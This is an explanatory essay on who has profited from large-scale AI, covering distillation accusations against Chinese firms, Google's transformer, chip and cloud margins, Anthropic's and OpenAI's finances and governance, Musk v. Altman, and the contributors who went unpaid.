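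On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies also said that distillation had narrowed the gap with American models and reduced the cost of research and computing, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

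China rejected the accusations the next day, as the Associated Press (2026) reported.

Distillation was probably not the core of these companies' pre-training. The agencies described billions of tokens of requests across millions of exchanges. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, so even 36 billion tokens taken from American models would be a thousandth of that. Copied answers could matter much more in the later stages of training, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. The companies could therefore have depended on distillation for some important abilities and still done most of the work themselves. The public evidence comes mainly from the American companies and government, which have an interest in tighter restrictions.

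Kratsios argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities as American companies get better at detecting distillation. If he is right, open-weight models should fall further behind than the four months Epoch AI found, because several of the strongest are Chinese.

### Whether Google lost much

Google's defenders can still argue that the company lost little, because it did not need to own the transformer if it had what others needed to profit from it. Google had been using its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015, so it depended less on NVIDIA than its rivals did. It also had data centres around the world and could offer a new model to billions of people through its search engine, the Chrome browser and Android phones.

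Once Google decided to compete, these assets helped a great deal. It merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model, which it had trained on TPUs, that December. Alphabet reported 400 million monthly users for the Gemini app in May 2025 and 650 million by October. In its report on the September 2026 advisory, the Associated Press listed Gemini among the most advanced American models, alongside Claude, GPT and Grok. Outsiders mention programming as one gap. Axios reported that Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, told his followers Google needed to catch up there.

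Google also earns money when its rivals use the transformer. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPU chips. EMI had no comparable business supplying its rivals. Google invented the transformer, as EMI invented the CT scanner, but like General Electric, it already had the means to sell the technology.

On this reading, Teece's account works well. It predicts that a published algorithm will bring its inventor little direct profit, and that companies with data centres and distribution will gain as training gets more expensive. It also explains why Character.AI and Adept eventually made deals with Google and Amazon.

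The account fits the years from 2017 to 2022 less well. OpenAI started with almost none of Google's assets, yet it took the lead in language models and then in chatbots, partly because the assets it needed were more generic than they looked. Microsoft could build a cluster from NVIDIA's chips, and OpenAI could get access to it by contract. Teece warns that a partner who supplies important assets may become a competitor. Microsoft now develops its own models, but OpenAI had already established itself.

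Distribution was also generic. A company selling scanners needed a sales force and technicians in many cities, but OpenAI could put ChatGPT on a website and let people tell one another about it. By October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Google reported fewer users for Gemini, even though it counted anyone who had used the app once in a month, so its much larger distribution had not yet made up for a late start.

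Teece's 1986 framework also treats complementary assets as an advantage to whoever owns them. Google had the best assets for selling the transformer, but they were also partly a reason to wait. It had the most to lose from an early release because a chatbot's mistakes could damage its search business.

Teece's 2018 paper addresses another weakness of his 1986 account, which was about single products, such as a scanner. The transformer, by contrast, can go into thousands of products in different industries. Teece calls inventions of this kind enabling technologies and gives AI as an example. He writes that their pioneers can typically keep "only a tiny fraction of the value" because so much of the benefit goes to others. By that standard Google did well, since it makes one of the leading models and sells chips to a competitor.

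Secrecy would probably not have given Google lasting control either. Other groups already had most of the transformer's parts in 2017, and if they were one or two years from combining them, Google could have gained only about that much time. It would also have lost researchers who wanted to publish and gone without outsiders' improvements to the design. FlashAttention, for example, came from a university group in 2022, and Google's software now includes a version of it for TPUs.

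## Who has gained money and control from large-scale AI

So far, the largest profits from large-scale AI have gone to companies that sell computing power. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the three months to late October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, spent more than they took in over roughly the same period, although their founders, employees and investors have become very rich on paper.

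### Revenue and profit at each layer

The figures in this table cover different periods, and Amazon's include ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

| Company | What it sells | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | chip designs and systems | $115.8 billion, August to October 2026 | $65.3 billion net profit |
| TSMC | chip manufacturing | about $122 billion, 2025 | about $55 billion net profit |
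| Amazon Web Services | cloud computing | about $129 billion, 2025 | about $46 billion operating profit |
| Anthropic | models | $17.0 billion, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion operating loss |
| OpenAI | models | $13.1 billion, 2025 | about $21 billion operating loss |

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centre equipment brought in 93 percent of its revenue. More than half of that, $60.1 billion, came from the largest cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia therefore depends on a few customers continuing to build data centres. Its commitments to its own suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion and could become a burden if demand fell.

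TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the chips that Nvidia and others design. Almost no other company can make the most advanced chips in large numbers, and TSMC kept about 45 percent of its 2025 revenue as net profit. But Nvidia, which has no chip factories, earned more in one quarter than TSMC did in all of 2025.

Cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. They spend the money long before they earn it back, and Amazon alone planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. Amazon and Google also gain from owning shares in Anthropic, one of their customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the stated value of its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That was more than its cloud business earned in all of 2025, but it was a paper gain on shares Amazon still owned and did not come from customer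 payments.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

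Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026), so it depends on how much they use the models. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue that year came from customers it later found breaking its rules.

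Anthropic's net losses are much larger than its operating losses. It lost $104 billion in nine months on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). But $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly for convertible notes, a kind of loan that turns into shares. As Anthropic's value rises, the shares it owes the lenders become more valuable, and it has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays no cash. Its operating losses over the same nine months were about $1.3 billion, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. The same effect was smaller in 2025, when an accounting charge made up $34 billion of a $42 billion net loss, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026).

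OpenAI has spent much more on its operations than it has earned from them. Its revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). But it spent $34 billion in 2025 and had a net loss of about $38.5 billion, according to the audited accounts reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026).

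OpenAI's losses continued in 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported operating losses of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third. Three weeks later, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put the last quarter's loss at $13.5 billion without explaining the difference. OpenAI is a private company, so most of these numbers come from leaks.

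OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The company expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. It has also committed to $750 billion of computing infrastructure through 2030, according to *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026), so it will need much more revenue or investment.

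### An illustration: where one dollar goes

Companies' published margins show roughly who keeps each dollar that a customer pays a model developer, though the split of each company's costs is a guess.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, which excludes stock compensation and donation charges, was 15 percent. By that measure, Anthropic kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue and spent 85. Its short-notice rentals of computing power alone took 29 cents. If it spent 60 cents on computing power in total, a cloud company with the same 35 percent margin as Amazon's cloud business would keep 21 of those cents and spend 39.

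The illustration assumes that two-thirds of that 39 cents pays for Nvidia equipment. Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), or 67 percent of its revenue. The illustration also assumes that TSMC, whose operating margin is about 50 percent, receives 2.5 cents.

| Company | Receives | Margin | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
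| Model developer | 100 cents | 15% | 15 cents |
| Cloud company | 60 cents | 35% | 21 cents |
| Nvidia | 26 cents | 67% | 17 cents |
| TSMC | 2.5 cents | 50% | 1 cent |

The other 46 cents go to employees, electricity, buildings, memory chips and everything else.

The cloud company's share is the least certain, because renting out AI chips may be much less profitable than the rest of its business. The Information reported in 2025 that Oracle had made a gross profit of about 14 cents per dollar of revenue from renting out Nvidia servers in one quarter. At that margin, the cloud company would keep 8 cents and Nvidia would keep 23. Nvidia earns nothing when Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Google or Amazon.

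The 15 cents also overstates the developer's gain. By ordinary accounting, Anthropic lost about 3 cents on each dollar of revenue that quarter. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and had to cover the other $1.60 from investors or its reserves. Some of the profit of chip and cloud companies therefore comes from investors who hope AI developers will make money later, not from people who use AI now.

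### What Anthropic's public offering was worth, and to whom

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. Landymore puts the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. By early December the shares were trading 45 percent above the offer price, according to Forlini.

A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares, and it can move in the opposite direction from profit. Nvidia's shares fell about 13 percent after it announced record earnings in November, when it faced an accounting investigation and a change of leadership. Market value also depends on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) used Anthropic's share counts to calculate a value of $916 billion to $1.24 trillion, depending on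 the price within the preliminary $70 to $78 range and on whether shares promised to employees were included.

Those promised shares would be worth about $207 billion at $74 each, the middle of the preliminary range. They consist of options on 1.77 billion shares and rights to another 1.03 billion, held by employees and others. That is about $39 million for each of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September. A typical employee will get less, because former employees may hold some of these shares, early employees probably hold far more than recent ones, and people with options must pay to use them.

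Most of the gains were still unrealized when Anthropic listed. Under the preliminary plan, existing shareholders were to sell only 23.6 million shares, worth about $1.7 billion, of the 825 million on offer. Anthropic was to sell the rest to raise money for itself.

Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7 percent of its stock after the offering and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At $74 a share, with 13.09 billion shares outstanding, Amazon's stake would be worth about $142 billion and Google's about $133 billion. Amazon had committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic in total, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

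Investors' gains depended heavily on when they sold. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, invested in Anthropic in 2021 and came to own about 8 percent of it. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold that stake in 2024 for $884 million. Even if later share issues had cut the stake to 2 percent, it would have been worth about $19 billion at the 2026 price. The buyers therefore made most of the money from FTX's early, risky investment.

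Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its first public filing and still had $131 billion. It will need the money because it has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70 billion due within a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over that year.

### How OpenAI stopped being only a charity

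OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it could accept donations but couldn't sell shares. Its leaders' emails about the cost of compute show that by 2017 they believed they would need far more money than donors were likely to give.

OpenAI's first solution, in 2019, was to create a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investment but limited investors' returns. The first investors could get back up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2025. It also supplied the computers, and in return got a share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to use its technology.

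OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the company, but that control proved limited in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employees who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Although Microsoft had no vote in these decisions, it had the computers the staff would need to continue their work elsewhere.

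The cost of compute also put pressure on OpenAI to change its structure again. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In October OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The restructuring removed the limit on returns and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares.

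| Owner | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | 23.3% |
| Employees and other investors | about 47% | 54.2% |

OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, nearly a thousand times what donors had given. The Foundation can also appoint and dismiss the company's directors, so it kept formal control with about a quarter of the shares. Critics replied that the two boards had nearly the same members, which makes it unclear who would use that power against the company's management. The Foundation also gave up its claim to everything above the old limit, which would have been worth most if OpenAI far exceeded expectations.

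Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their partnership at the same time. Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence before then. OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, its main supplier. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's other computing contracts, which left OpenAI freer to choose its suppliers.

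### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million while it was a nonprofit. He argued in court that Altman and Greg Brockman had persuaded him to support a charity and then used it to enrich themselves and Microsoft. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, but offered an early trial.

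In January 2026 Musk's lawyers asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion, based on an expert's estimate of what OpenAI and Microsoft had gained from his contributions. The larger sum is about 3,500 times what he gave. By the time of the verdict, news reports such as *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) were calling the case a $150 billion lawsuit.

OpenAI answered that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit company and had wanted to run it. Emails published by OpenAI support this. In 2017 he discussed terms that would have given him initial control, and he left after the other founders rejected them. Musk could reply that a rejected proposal did not release OpenAI from its promises to donors. He also had a commercial interest in the case because he owned xAI, a competitor.

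On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Under a statute of limitations, the time for bringing a claim usually starts to run when the person knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, more than five years before the federal lawsuit. Emails disclosed in the case show that Musk knew about it then, because he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. The jury did not accept Musk's best argument on timing, which was that he accepted a limited for-profit arm in 2019 and understood only later that the company would take over the charity.

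The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise. To get a ruling on that, Musk would first have to win an appeal against the finding on the deadline.

The verdict doesn't settle any question of credit either, because the jury did not have to decide who thought of scaling up, who invented what, or how much of OpenAI's success was due to Musk. His damages claim, however, attributed a large part of OpenAI's value to his early money, advice and reputation. That claim has some merit, since Musk provided a little under a third of the nonprofit's donations in the years when it was hiring the people who later built GPT. But he left the board four months before GPT-1, and Microsoft paid for the cluster that trained GPT-3.

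### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's arrangement from inside, and they separated votes from money more thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its stock comes in several classes:

- The seven founders' company holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no right to profits.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.
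- Business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold shares with full economic rights but generally no vote.
- Members of the public get one vote per share.

Anthropic's trust looks more independent than OpenAI's Foundation, but it may be less powerful than it seems. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that the founders will in practice run the company as long as enough of them stay. If he is right, Anthropic's public purpose depends mainly on its seven founders, who also own much of its stock.

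Amazon and Google can't outvote Anthropic's other shareholders, but Anthropic depends on them for computing and sales. It has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, twelve times the $10 billion that Google agreed to invest alongside the offering. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' online marketplaces, which bill the customers and take a fee. Anthropic lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors.

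A supplier in that position could limit a developer's growth without casting a vote, by giving its own models priority on new chips. Anthropic is better protected against this than OpenAI was in 2019, because it buys from several rival suppliers, each of which would lose a large customer if it treated Anthropic badly. Google would also damage its own investment in Anthropic. Anthropic is now building dedicated data centres to replace its expensive short-term rentals, which should reduce its dependence further, but it needs steady funding to pay for them.

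### What users have gained

Economic history suggests that the people who use AI should get most of its benefit, which profits and share prices don't measure. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) compared company profits with productivity growth in the United States between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and nearly all the rest of the value went to consumers.

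The transformer fits this pattern well, since Google gave the design away and its rivals used it, but Nvidia so far does not. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia would earn about $261 billion a year. If that were 2.2 percent of the value AI creates, the total would be nearly $12 trillion a year, more than a third of US economic output. AI is almost certainly not producing that much yet, so Nvidia's share of the present benefits must be much higher than Nordhaus's average.

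The comparison is rough because Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on capital, averaged across the whole economy over half a century. Nvidia sells a scarce product at the height of a building boom, mostly to companies that hope to benefit later. Its margin could fall towards the historical pattern as competitors catch up, and it has already forecast a slightly lower margin for its next quarter.

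The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) tried to measure users' gains directly in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They asked Americans how much money it would take for them to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which comes to about $97 billion for 2024 when multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months. OpenAI's worldwide revenue that year was $3.7 billion.

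This method can overstate value because people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But the estimate leaves out businesses and users in other countries, and many more people now use far better models. Even if the true value for 2024 was a quarter of the estimate, American users gained several times what OpenAI earned worldwide. Most of them paid nothing, and in late 2025 only about one in twenty ChatGPT users had a subscription.

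Paying customers also get more for their money, because the price of a given level of ability keeps falling. Anthropic calculated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million. That money stayed with its customers, many of which are businesses that may keep it as profit rather than pass it on.

### Contributors who got little or nothing

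Books, articles and computer code supplied much of what the models learned, but most of their authors have not been paid. Book authors have had the most success in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over pirated books. That was about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works, before legal fees. Anthropic made the first payment of $450 million in August 2026, according to Allmind. The full settlement equals about eight days of the company's third-quarter revenue.

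The settlement covered the pirated copies, not the use of books for training. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so it didn't need the authors' permission. Authors whose books Anthropic had bought and scanned therefore got nothing from the settlement.

Programmers have done worse. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by anonymous programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from GitHub, a site where developers share software. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the court found that the programmers had not given clear enough notice of a claim about using code as an input to AI. As in Musk's case, the court didn't rule on whether the defendants had done anything wrong.

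Some academic inventors gained much more than others. Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever sold their three-person company to Google for $44 million soon after AlexNet, and Sutskever later co-founded two AI companies. Dzmitry Bahdanau's attention method earned him a reputation but no right to a share of any company's revenue. Universities and public funders generally own no part of the companies that use the research they paid for, though governments do collect taxes. The universities and funders meant the research to be free for anyone to use, so the companies did not wrongly take it from them.

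Workers who prepared the training data had less choice and less recognition. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. Some workers described lasting psychological harm.

People who never use AI can also pay for it through their electricity bills. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest power grid in the United States, calculated that demand from data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025 and 2026. The grid's customers share that cost.
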